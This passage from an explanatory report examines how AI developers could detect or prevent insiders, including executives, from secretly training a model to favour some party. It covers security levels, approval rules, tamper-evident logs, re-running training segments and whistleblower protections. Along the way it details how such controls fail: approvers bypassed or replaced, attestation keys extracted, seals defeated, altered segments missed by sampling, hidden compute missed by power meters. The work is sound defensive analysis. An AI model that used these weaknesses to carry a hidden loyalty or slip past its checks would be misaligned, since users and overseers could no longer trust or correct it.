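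Publishing prompts lets outsiders look for favoritism, but they have to trust that the published version is the one in use. The around-the-clock team might have shortened the May incident, though users noticed it within hours because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations.

### What RAND recommends against insiders

RAND defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a developer could probably stop at each one. The table shows what the levels add against insiders.

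| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures that limit insiders |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | Access by role; a log of who opened the weights |
| **SL2** | Professional but opportunistic hackers | More restrictions and logging, but RAND does not count insiders among the threats |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Two approvers for changes to sensitive code; a security review before sensitive actions; background checks |
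| **SL4** | Most operations by leading state hackers | At least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that gives access to the weights; a veto for the security team |
| **SL5** | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody, however senior, works with the system alone |

At SL3, RAND says staff must have no way to bypass the two approvers, whether through a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. xAI's process did not meet this requirement. The SL4 delay would also have helped, because a change proposed at 3:15 a.m. could not have gone live before other people had seen it.

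RAND wrote these levels to prevent the theft of weights, and some of the measures do little against tampering. RAND recommends strict limits on how much data can leave the company because a thief has to move an enormous file out, but those limits don't address someone instilling a loyalty, who only needs to get a small amount of data in. The approvals, delays and rules against working alone help against both, but a company that has reached SL4 for theft may be well below that level for tampering.

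Few developers were close to SL4 in 2025, by Thiergart's informal estimate in *Security*, a talk about protecting model weights. She thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while some were much lower. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. The higher levels are also expensive, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would slow work or damage a company's culture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to research secrets and concluded that levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a company operates.

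### Which insiders developers promise to stop

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined by their access rather than their skill. The term covered anyone who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. The standard therefore left out many of the people best placed to instill a secret loyalty. Anthropic did include other employees in the standard's scope and promised controls on "basic insider risk", according to the text quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post.

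In October 2024, Anthropic said it intended to end persistent, high-privilege access to model weights by using multi-party authorization and mandatory code review. Staff who needed temporary access would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic called these plans non-binding.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 goes much further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could do little to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO", and specifically mentions unauthorized changes to models. But it says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

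Regardless of what its competitors do, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work at the same threshold and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by insiders. The search will also look for training data that conflicts with the published document describing how its models should behave. This plan is closer to detection than to approval. The search could be a very useful check for secret loyalties, provided that executives cannot change what it looks for.

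Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 does not cover insiders, so the framework recommends protection against them only once a model is already accelerating AI research.

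### When an executive controls the approvers

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons does not apply to the US president. Two officers must turn their keys to launch, but the president alone can order the launch, and nobody has a legal right to veto it. AI developers have similar arrangements. Under Anthropic's July policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and a release can go ahead. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or their chosen delegate decides.

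That is normal for a company and does not mean that either chief executive could secretly replace a checkpoint. An executive who has the authority to decide whether to release a model, but not the technical power to release one without signatures, still needs staff to sign. The danger is that the executive can appoint more agreeable approvers or order an engineer to turn off the signature check.

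An executive can get past approvers by dismissing them, but doing so attracts attention. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order that evening. The public outcry helped start the impeachment process. An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would have more to lose from such attention, since the plan depends on nobody asking questions. Requiring several approvers is a much weaker safeguard if the executive can quietly reassign them, or if AI agents do the approving.

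A company can make it harder to replace an approver quietly by requiring the board's consent to remove one and a month's notice before a new one can sign. RAND recommends that the security team be able to veto decisions in practice as well as on paper. For SL4, it also recommends telling staff how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report illegitimate access if a senior official is involved.

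### A signature from outside the company

A stronger safeguard is to require approval from someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as an auditor or a regulator. Forethought suggests that contracts between governments and AI companies should give each side a veto over particularly dangerous projects or deployments, and that regulators could require approval for some of them. It expects these safeguards to last longer because a company's leader cannot remove them alone.

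Forethought also mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent for sharing decisions between countries. The United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, and the two governments dropped the requirement in 1948, when the United States was the much stronger partner. A developer that a government depends on might similarly negotiate an end to a veto.

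Anthropic already has a similar requirement for one kind of decision. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models pose comparable risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform both bodies. The approval covers the risk report and isn't tied to the hash of a specific checkpoint.

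Requiring an outside signature delays releases. If a company releases a checkpoint every two weeks and the signatory takes three days, its releases spend 78 days a year waiting. Some of that waiting does little harm because staff can work on the next version meanwhile, but a competitor could use the time to get ahead. The delay would be far worse for internal checkpoints, which researchers may replace many times a day. It makes sense to reserve the outside key for public releases, for models that will train or monitor other models, and for changes to the list of approvers. A company should never need it to return to an approved checkpoint.

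The risk to confidentiality depends on what the signatory has to know. To judge whether a model has a hidden loyalty, the signatory would need the access of an AAL-3 auditor, including training data and weights that competitors and foreign spies would want. But a signatory who sees only the hash and the internal approvers' names and signatures can still refuse to sign if an approver is missing or was appointed last week, and can phone the approvers to ask whether anyone pressured them. These checks would reveal almost nothing confidential and would help against an executive who overrides or replaces people, but not against an insider who had deceived all the approvers.

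The outside signatory might also be untrustworthy. A government agency with a key could block a release for political reasons, or refuse to sign unless the model is made loyal to the agency. If two independent bodies held keys and a release needed only one of their signatures, neither could block it alone, but the company could choose the more lenient body.

Whoever holds the signing key, the requirement works only if the computers that run models block any model without a valid signature. A chief executive whose company owns its data centers could have staff install release software that skips the check for an outside signature. If a cloud company ran the check on its own machines, the executive would also need that company's help to bypass it, but only for models that run on those machines.

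## Records that reveal tampering

An executive who can have staff install different release software can usually have them edit its logs too. Whoever owns a disk can always erase it, so the "tamper-proof" logging that Banerjee and Aarne call for is a less realistic aim than a tamper-evident log, in which any later change leaves a sign that outsiders can check. Brundage and colleagues would require a tamper-evident log at AAL-4. The cryptography is decades old, and much of the difficulty is in applying it to AI training.

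### How a log shows that someone changed it

Tamper-evident logs use hashes, the short codes that also identify checkpoints when approvers sign them. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash covers a new entry and the hash before it. Suppose the cooking company logs three training runs, and H stands for the hashing program:

- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
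- hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)
- hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

If someone edits entry 1 to hide the Olivar conversations, hash 1 changes, which changes hash 2 and then hash 3. The latest hash therefore depends on the log's whole history.

An executive could still have staff edit the entry and recompute all the later hashes, which takes seconds and produces a consistent chain. To guard against this, the company has to send its latest hash, perhaps every hour, to outside witnesses such as an auditor and a regulator, who learn practically nothing about the entries from it. An auditor who later receives the log can recompute the hashes and compare them with the witnesses' copies. If the 2 p.m. hash matches and the 3 p.m. hash does not, someone has changed what the company logged between 2 and 3 p.m.

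A single witness might collude with the company or lose its records, so having several is better. They should also compare their copies, because a dishonest company could keep two versions of the log and show each to different people.

To check a hash chain, an auditor needs the whole log. A Merkle tree lets them check one entry without seeing the others. Software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries, an auditor who has the root can confirm entry 3 using only that entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. In a log of a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. A developer could therefore show an auditor the record of one training run and keep the rest of the log confidential.

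### Certificate Transparency

The web already depends on logs like these. Browsers use digital certificates, issued by certificate authorities, to check that a site claiming to be a bank belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone used them to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as Merkle trees.

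An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and the log operators return signed promises to include it. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack these promises. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates in their names. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Employees of Symantec, a large authority, had issued it during testing. Further investigation revealed many more improper certificates, and the major browsers eventually stopped trusting certificates from Symantec.

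Certificate Transparency let Google find out quickly about the certificate Symantec's employees had issued, though it did not prevent them from issuing it. It works partly because browsers refuse unlogged certificates, so an insider gains nothing by keeping one out of the logs. An AI company's customers never see the model's weights, so the release software or a cloud company would have to refuse unlogged checkpoints on their behalf.

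It also works because Google knows which certificates it has requested and can recognize a false one immediately. This is harder to reproduce for AI, because no outsider knows which training runs a developer ought to have made. An auditor can compare the log with a list of approved projects, as the cooking company's auditor did, but an executive may control that list as well.

### What an AI developer would record

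A useful log would let an auditor trace a released checkpoint back to the random weights it started from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes publishing codes for each run that commit the developer to a particular dataset, starting weights, settings and final weights. The developer could also record the version of the training code and the approvers' signatures. If a run starts from weights that are neither random nor produced by an earlier logged run, some training took place outside the log.

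The company's own software writes these records, so the auditor also needs a reason to trust the software. Hardware attestation can provide one. A chip uses a secret key, built in by its manufacturer, to sign a statement of which software it has loaded, and the auditor checks the signature with a matching public key. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any technical method. But they expect insiders to be able to bypass these features until research progresses substantially, and some existing chips might need replacing.

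Attestation hardware can fail if its signing keys leak, its software has flaws, or someone compromises the manufacturer or a supplier. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could in some cases extract the keys that Intel's secure processors use for attestation. Chipmakers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks, and a company that owns its data centers has unrestricted physical access to the servers in them.

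People can also copy some tamper-evident seals on server cabinets or reopen them without leaving a mark, and inspectors often don't know what to look for. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined more than 200 kinds of seal and defeated all of them, mostly with simple tools. Baker and colleagues suggest adding cameras and inspections. Seals and attestation are therefore much better at revealing tampering by a lone engineer than by the owner of the building.

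### Matching the deployed model to the audited one

Deployment is easier to verify than training because a deployed model's weights stay fixed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that hardware could produce signed receipts showing which model handled a request and whether particular safeguards were running. The receipts should also cover the system prompt, since whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 did not need to alter its weights.

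An auditor with a copy of the approved weights could also pick real requests at random, run them again and compare the results with the company's. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that models produced identical results, down to the last bit, as long as the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work among chips stayed the same. The company would have to disclose those conditions and the random numbers it used to choose each word. If the requests came from the auditor's own anonymous customer accounts, the company could not select them.

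Some developers may refuse to give an auditor the weights, but they could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about the weights without revealing them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer first commits to a checkpoint, using a code that fixes its weights. The auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how the committed model scores on them. A prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations for a model with 13 billion weights. The developer cannot switch models after seeing the test, but the auditor still has to choose passages that would reveal the loyalty.

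### Why training is harder to check

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training runs last for weeks, every step depends on the ones before it, and many steps use random numbers. Even with the same data, code and random numbers, two untampered runs usually end with slightly different weights.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip and how many chips share the work. A tiny difference in one step changes the weights that the next step starts from.

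An auditor who repeats part of a run therefore has to allow for some difference, and a small alteration may fit within the allowance. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing method on very small models. In one case the allowance was so large that a segment passed even though nobody had computed 15 of its 50 steps.

Storage is another obstacle. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would need 20 petabytes. Restarting a run from a checkpoint also requires other data, which can be larger than the weights. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the trainer save every checkpoint for one stretch of training and publish the root of a Merkle tree. The trainer would then learn which segments the auditor wants and delete the rest. They estimate that this would reduce storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The choice of segments has to stay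 unpredictable until the run ends, or an insider could wait to tamper until the checks were over.

Researchers have made a lot of progress on repeatability. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train in a way that gives identical results on the same equipment, although this can slow one core operation by up to 37.9%. An auditor may need identical results on different equipment, which is harder. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues achieved this for a model with 1.6 billion weights in *OPEN-1B* (2026). Anyone can repeat any step of its training on several kinds of chip, including those in ordinary computers, and check the result against a published hash. The training took about a month on 48 chips, at roughly a fifth of the usual speed.

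Two months later, *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips when training a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps. The training used a 4-bit number format, which reduces the computation needed but is more sensitive to rounding. The method made each step 12% to 61% slower with larger inputs, and up to 77% slower with smaller ones. This overhead is much lower than OPEN-1B's, although 200 steps is a tiny fraction of a full training run.

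Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combined repetition with a hash chain. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeats about 1% of the steps during training. With models of up to 2 billion weights, it caught almost all data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found effective. In the main tests, it made training at most 19% slower. However, the fast version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines, and assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption is weak when a determined insider has months to study the program.

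A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would avoid that assumption, but generating one would take far too long. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving OPEN-1B's roughly 85,000 training steps would take almost two and a half years, and the actual time would be longer because its steps were much larger.

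### Re-running part of the training

Auditors will probably have to repeat a sample. If an insider has altered a fraction f of the segments and the auditor repeats n of them, chosen at random, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If repeating an altered segment always exposes the change, an auditor who repeats 300 randomly chosen segments has about a 95% chance of catching an insider who altered 1% of the run's segments, whether the run has 10,000 segments or 10 million. If the insider altered only one segment in a run of 10,000, the chance falls to about 3%, and the auditor would need to repeat 9,500 segments to reach 95%.

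Nguyen and colleagues repeated 10 segments of each run and found roughly what the formula predicts. When 10% of a run was fabricated, 31% to 49% of the runs passed, compared with a predicted 35%. When half was fabricated, none passed. They calculated that their check would catch a single altered segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a mostly fabricated run but bad at finding one brief addition, which might be enough to create a secret loyalty.

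The auditor has a better chance if the company records the hash of the weights at the start and end of every segment. Each segment must start from the weights the previous one produced, and the last must end with the released model. Comparing hashes is so quick that the auditor can check all 10,000 connections between segments. Nguyen and colleagues had not built this check, and they note that without it someone could submit the records of one run with the model from another.

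If the chain is complete, an insider who has trained a loyal copy elsewhere cannot simply substitute it. They must either log the extra training truthfully, in which case a search of the data may find it, or enter a false segment. Baker and colleagues list quick tests that an auditor could run on every segment to look for false ones, such as checking that the weights do not jump suddenly and that the model has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on. These tests have had only limited trials so far.

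The auditor can also choose some segments deliberately. A late, brief change would fall in post-training. If 500 of the 10,000 segments belong to that stage, repeating all of them would take about 5% of the original run's computation and leave no gap in that stage. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training material, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have made it fully reproducible in at least one system.

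Even a perfect repetition shows only that the recorded data and code produced the model. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove biases. If someone put the Olivar conversations in the approved dataset, every hash will match and the assistant will still favor Olivar.

### Training that nobody logged

A log shows only what the company recorded, so a flawless log can still omit an entire training run. The chain of records behind a released checkpoint makes this less serious, because a hidden run does no harm until its result is used. But a hidden model could be used without being released, either to write training data for a logged model or to assist with research inside the company.

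Compute accounting is meant to reveal hidden runs. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains, an inspector adds up the computing used for declared and verified work and compares it with what the chips could have done. If little is left over, the chips could not also have done a large hidden run. But even honest figures rarely match exactly. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

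Measuring electricity does not solve this, because the energy needed for one operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss on NVIDIA's A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, it was still 5.9% of declared capacity.

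A company that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. A meter that could miss 5.9% of that use could leave about 425,000 chip-hours unexplained. If each of Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 conversations had 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), a single modern chip could train their 32-billion-weight model on them in very roughly eight hours. The unexplained chip-hours would be enough for about 50,000 such runs. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At that scale, accounting could make it hard to train a new frontier model in secret, but it can't rule out a small fine-tuning run.

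Sensors that recognize what kind of work a chip is doing might catch smaller runs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured one chip's electric current and taught a detector what permitted work (answering requests and sitting idle) looked like. In the main test, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, some only five seconds long, usually within about three seconds.

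This is an impressive result for machines that should never train anything. The detector would help much less in a research cluster, where training is normal and auditors need to know whether a particular run has approval. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

The method also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When part of Kimpson's recording was incomplete, the detector raised no alarms and so missed all 188 episodes. An auditor can test for this by running some known training and checking that the alarm goes off, although Kimpson found that this test misses some corrupted recordings.

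### When the tools are suspect

Thompson's compiler showed that honest source code can produce a dishonest program if someone has tampered with the tools. Diverse double-compiling, which the computer scientist David A. Wheeler described in 2005, uses a second compiler to look for such tampering:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
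3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 contains different machine instructions from the suspect compiler but should do the same job. Step 2 should therefore produce an exact copy of the suspect compiler, if the suspect compiler came from that source code and always gives the same output for the same input. If the result differs from the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler may contain something that is not in its source code. If they match, the suspect compiler is clean unless the unrelated compiler contains the same tampering.

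An AI auditor could similarly repeat training segments on another manufacturer's chips, using separately written software. Rhyner and colleagues' method suits this because it computes exact sums before rounding, so every correct program gets the same answer. OPEN-1B's training can be repeated on many kinds of chip, but every repetition uses a library from Gensyn, the company that trained the model, so tampering in that library could affect them all in the same way. Neither approach helps if the insider put the harmful instruction in the source code itself, where only a reviewer would catch it.

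### Reviewing what employees ask AI assistants to do

The records described so far show what happened to a model, but they may not show why. As AI assistants take over the technical work, an insider increasingly has to tell one of them what to do. An instruction to make the next model secretly favor Olivar would look suspicious even if a training conversation about pesto did not. This is the main reason to log and review employees' instructions to AI research assistants. Anthropic has a similar plan to search its development logs for suspicious behavior by insiders.

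Reviewing the instructions takes much less work than reviewing everything the assistants do. Suppose 2,000 employees each give 50 instructions a day and an automated reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Three or four people could check the resulting 100 false alarms a day, at 15 minutes each.

Nobody knows how many real attempts such a reviewer would catch. An insider could divide the task into harmless-looking requests. The company can measure this risk by having trusted staff disguise test instructions this way and counting how many the reviewer flags. An insider could also use an assistant that the company does not log. The company can reduce that risk by giving only logged assistants, including the helpful-only versions, access to training systems.

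The privacy risks are serious. Employees may mention an illness, complain about a manager or draft a report of wrongdoing, and executives who could search the log freely might learn who was about to report them. A company could limit logging to accounts that can change models, training data or monitoring tools, and require two people to approve opening a flagged message. It could also delete the text after a fixed period and keep only the hashes, which would leave the chain intact. In Germany, employees' representatives have a legal say when an employer introduces software that can monitor staff, so a company with an office there might have to negotiate these limits.

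The chief executive's instructions matter most, but the security team that would normally review them works for the chief executive. An outside auditor, or a board committee with its own staff, should review them instead. The logging system should immediately send a hash of each instruction to a witness, so that nobody can later delete the instruction without being detected. Executives will object that their messages contain legal advice and acquisition plans. An automated filter that the auditor controls could pass on only messages about changing models, though it would sometimes make mistakes.

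An executive can keep their own name out of the log by asking a trusted engineer in person to type the instruction. The log will then show the engineer's name, which gives the engineer a strong reason to refuse or to tell someone.

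## Employees who report wrongdoing

An engineer who types a suspicious instruction on an executive's behalf knows who wanted it and perhaps why, and can tell an auditor where to look. An executive cannot change what employees remember, but can frighten them, pay them to stay quiet or ignore them.

### What tips find that audits miss

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members how the frauds they investigated were discovered. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Tips exposed 43% of them and external audits about 2%, although 83% of the organizations had external auditors checking their accounts. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly ten times as many frauds as external audits did.

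That survey covers only frauds that someone detected, so if frauds without witnesses usually stay hidden, tips look more reliable than they are. The 2% is also a harsh measure of auditors, who mainly check whether a company's accounts are accurate overall. Half of these frauds cost $104,000 or less, which a large company's auditor could easily miss.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the 152 cases that did not come out through the companies' own management, employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors about 10%. The gap between employees and auditors is much smaller here. A plausible explanation for employees' lead is that they learn about a fraud while doing their ordinary work, whereas an outsider has to go looking for it.

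Dyck and colleagues found that auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave US accountants more responsibility for finding fraud. The scandals probably made auditors more careful too, but the change suggests that auditors find more deception when looking for it is explicitly part of their job. This is another reason to name secret loyalties in the terms of an AI audit.

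### From noticing to recognizing

Suppose an executive has had the Olivar conversations added to the cooking assistant's training data. To report this, an employee has to notice the conversations, recognize that something is wrong and find someone to tell. That person then has to believe the report and act on it. Reporting exposes the loyalty only if every step succeeds.

Employees can notice only what they have access to. According to a Reuters report that NDTV published, OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects. Some employees worried that this made secrets easy to steal, and OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Restricting access is a sensible protection against theft, but it leaves fewer people who might happen to notice tampering. A company could compensate by giving a few reviewers from outside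 each project full access to that project.

An engineer who finds 400 conversations praising Olivar may assume that the marketing department has made a deal. People often see signs of wrongdoing without drawing the right conclusion. ACFE members who had investigated frauds said that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, yet the typical fraud lasted 12 months. The investigators already knew who was guilty, so the signs may have looked clearer to them than they had to colleagues.

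A simple rule would probably help more than asking staff to be vigilant. The company could give every employee access to a list of each person, company or government that it has deliberately trained a model to favor. An engineer who found training that favors anyone else would then have reason to report it, without needing to work out the motive.

Employees may also doubt that whistleblower laws cover reports of a secret loyalty. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an open letter about this problem, which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. Ordinary laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. An engineer who discovers a secret loyalty faces the same uncertainty, because the law on planting one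 through legitimate access is largely untested.

### Where the law lets an employee go

In ACFE's survey, 32% of whistleblowers who told someone directly, rather than using a hotline or similar system, went to their supervisor. Telling a supervisor may be enough to stop a lone engineer, but it could be disastrous if the supervisor is involved, so employees need other ways to report wrongdoing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, as the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. When nobody has broken the law, it protects reports of a catastrophic risk only if they come from "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who qualifies. *California § 1107* (2025), in the state's Labor Code, sets the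 threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A secretly loyal military model might reach that threshold, but one that slanted policy advice toward its principal for years might not.

Employees may be more likely to be protected if they report a violation. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, developers' published safety frameworks must address how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by insiders. If an engineer tampered with a model, a colleague could argue that the company had failed to follow its framework. If the chief executive ordered the tampering, the company could reply that the change was authorized. California's law may therefore protect reports about junior staff better than reports about their leaders.

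SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that developers must tell directors and officers about these reports at least quarterly, except for anyone accused of wrongdoing. The exception is useful, but an accused chief executive may still find out from a friend on the board.

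The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider bypass the company and report anonymously to the Commission's AI Office. They can also answer the office's questions without giving their names. The office has three months to tell them what it has done, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A secretly loyal model could help train a successor in that time. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has protected people who report AI Act violations from retaliation, but AIWI, which publishes guidance for AI whistleblowers, says this protection depends on having a contract under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but may have no protection beyond anonymity.

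The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 and tried to speed it through in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

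The U.S. Senate bill would protect reports of security lapses, but it defines these as lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI, by theft or other means, which leaves out tampering. To be protected, a report about a secret loyalty would have to concern a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Adding "alter" to the definition of a security lapse would remove much of the doubt about whether the bill covers such reports.

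| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | In force | Pending |
| **Whom it protects** | Employees with California contracts | People who learn of violations through their work, if their contract is under EU law | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **Does it cover secret loyalties?** | If the loyalty violates SB 53 or could cause a catastrophe | Probably, if the loyalty violates the AI Act | If the loyalty breaks federal law or poses a serious danger that the company fails to address |
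| **Does it name outside auditors as recipients?** | No | No; the official channel leads to the AI Office | No |

The last row shows a serious gap for an audit regime. According to PolicyRisk, SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or an internal investigator. The US bill lists regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and other people "working for the employer" who can investigate. A lawyer might argue that an auditor hired by the company fits that last description. The argument would be much harder to make for an auditor assigned by a regulator, so employees might have less protection when they talk to a more independent auditor.

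Until the law changes, the audit contract could give employees some of the protection they lack. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff, and the company could promise in the contract not to punish anyone for what they say. The auditor should choose whom to interview, and should speak with many people in private. If 60 employees each spend an hour with the auditor, the executive cannot tell which of them mentioned Olivar.

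### What reporting costs, and what it could pay

A legal right to report may not be enough for an employee with a lot to lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most people would find it hard to risk that much money, and the possible loss could deter them from reporting even if executives never mentioned it.

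SB 53 restricts agreements that prevent protected reports, and the US bill would not allow any contract to waive its protections. Even without such an agreement, equity gives a company influence over employees, because a report that damages the company also reduces the value of the reporter's shares. The company could at least give up any right to cancel or withhold shares an employee has already earned.

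Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can easily tell who is right, and those colleagues may decide to keep their own objections to themselves.

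In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 affected how often employees came forward. Their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work, but the finding is still a reason not to expect too much from new protections on their own.

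Financial rewards seem to work better. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industries, though healthcare workers might still differ in unmeasured ways.

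None of the three AI laws in the table offers such a bounty. In California, a share of the fine would not be enough. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says that amendments cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even 30% of that is $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. The False Claims Act might apply if a company knowingly sold the government a secretly loyal model while certifying that it had no hidden loyalties. For other cases, legislators would need a separate fund.

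A bounty should also reward early reporting. If the payment grows with the damage, an engineer who finds the Olivar conversations could earn more by waiting until the assistant has misled a million customers. A fixed payment, with a bonus for reporting before release, would remove the incentive to wait.

Bounties could encourage false accusations. In an earlier version of their study, Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous suits. But those suits go through courts, and a hotline is much easier to abuse. Honest mistakes could also be common. If 5,000 employees each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a mistaken report in a year, investigators will receive about five. If someone plants a loyalty in a model once every ten years, and every attempt leads to a report, investigators will still receive about 50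 mistaken reports per attempt.

Fifty false alarms in ten years is manageable if each is quick to check. A whistleblower who names a dataset or a training run gives an auditor something to look up, and a tamper-evident log would show whether anyone had changed the entry. The whistleblower would not have to smuggle out confidential files to be believed. Investigators should keep the name of the accused confidential until they have checked the records, because an insider might use a false accusation to get an honest approver removed.

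### Warnings at OpenAI

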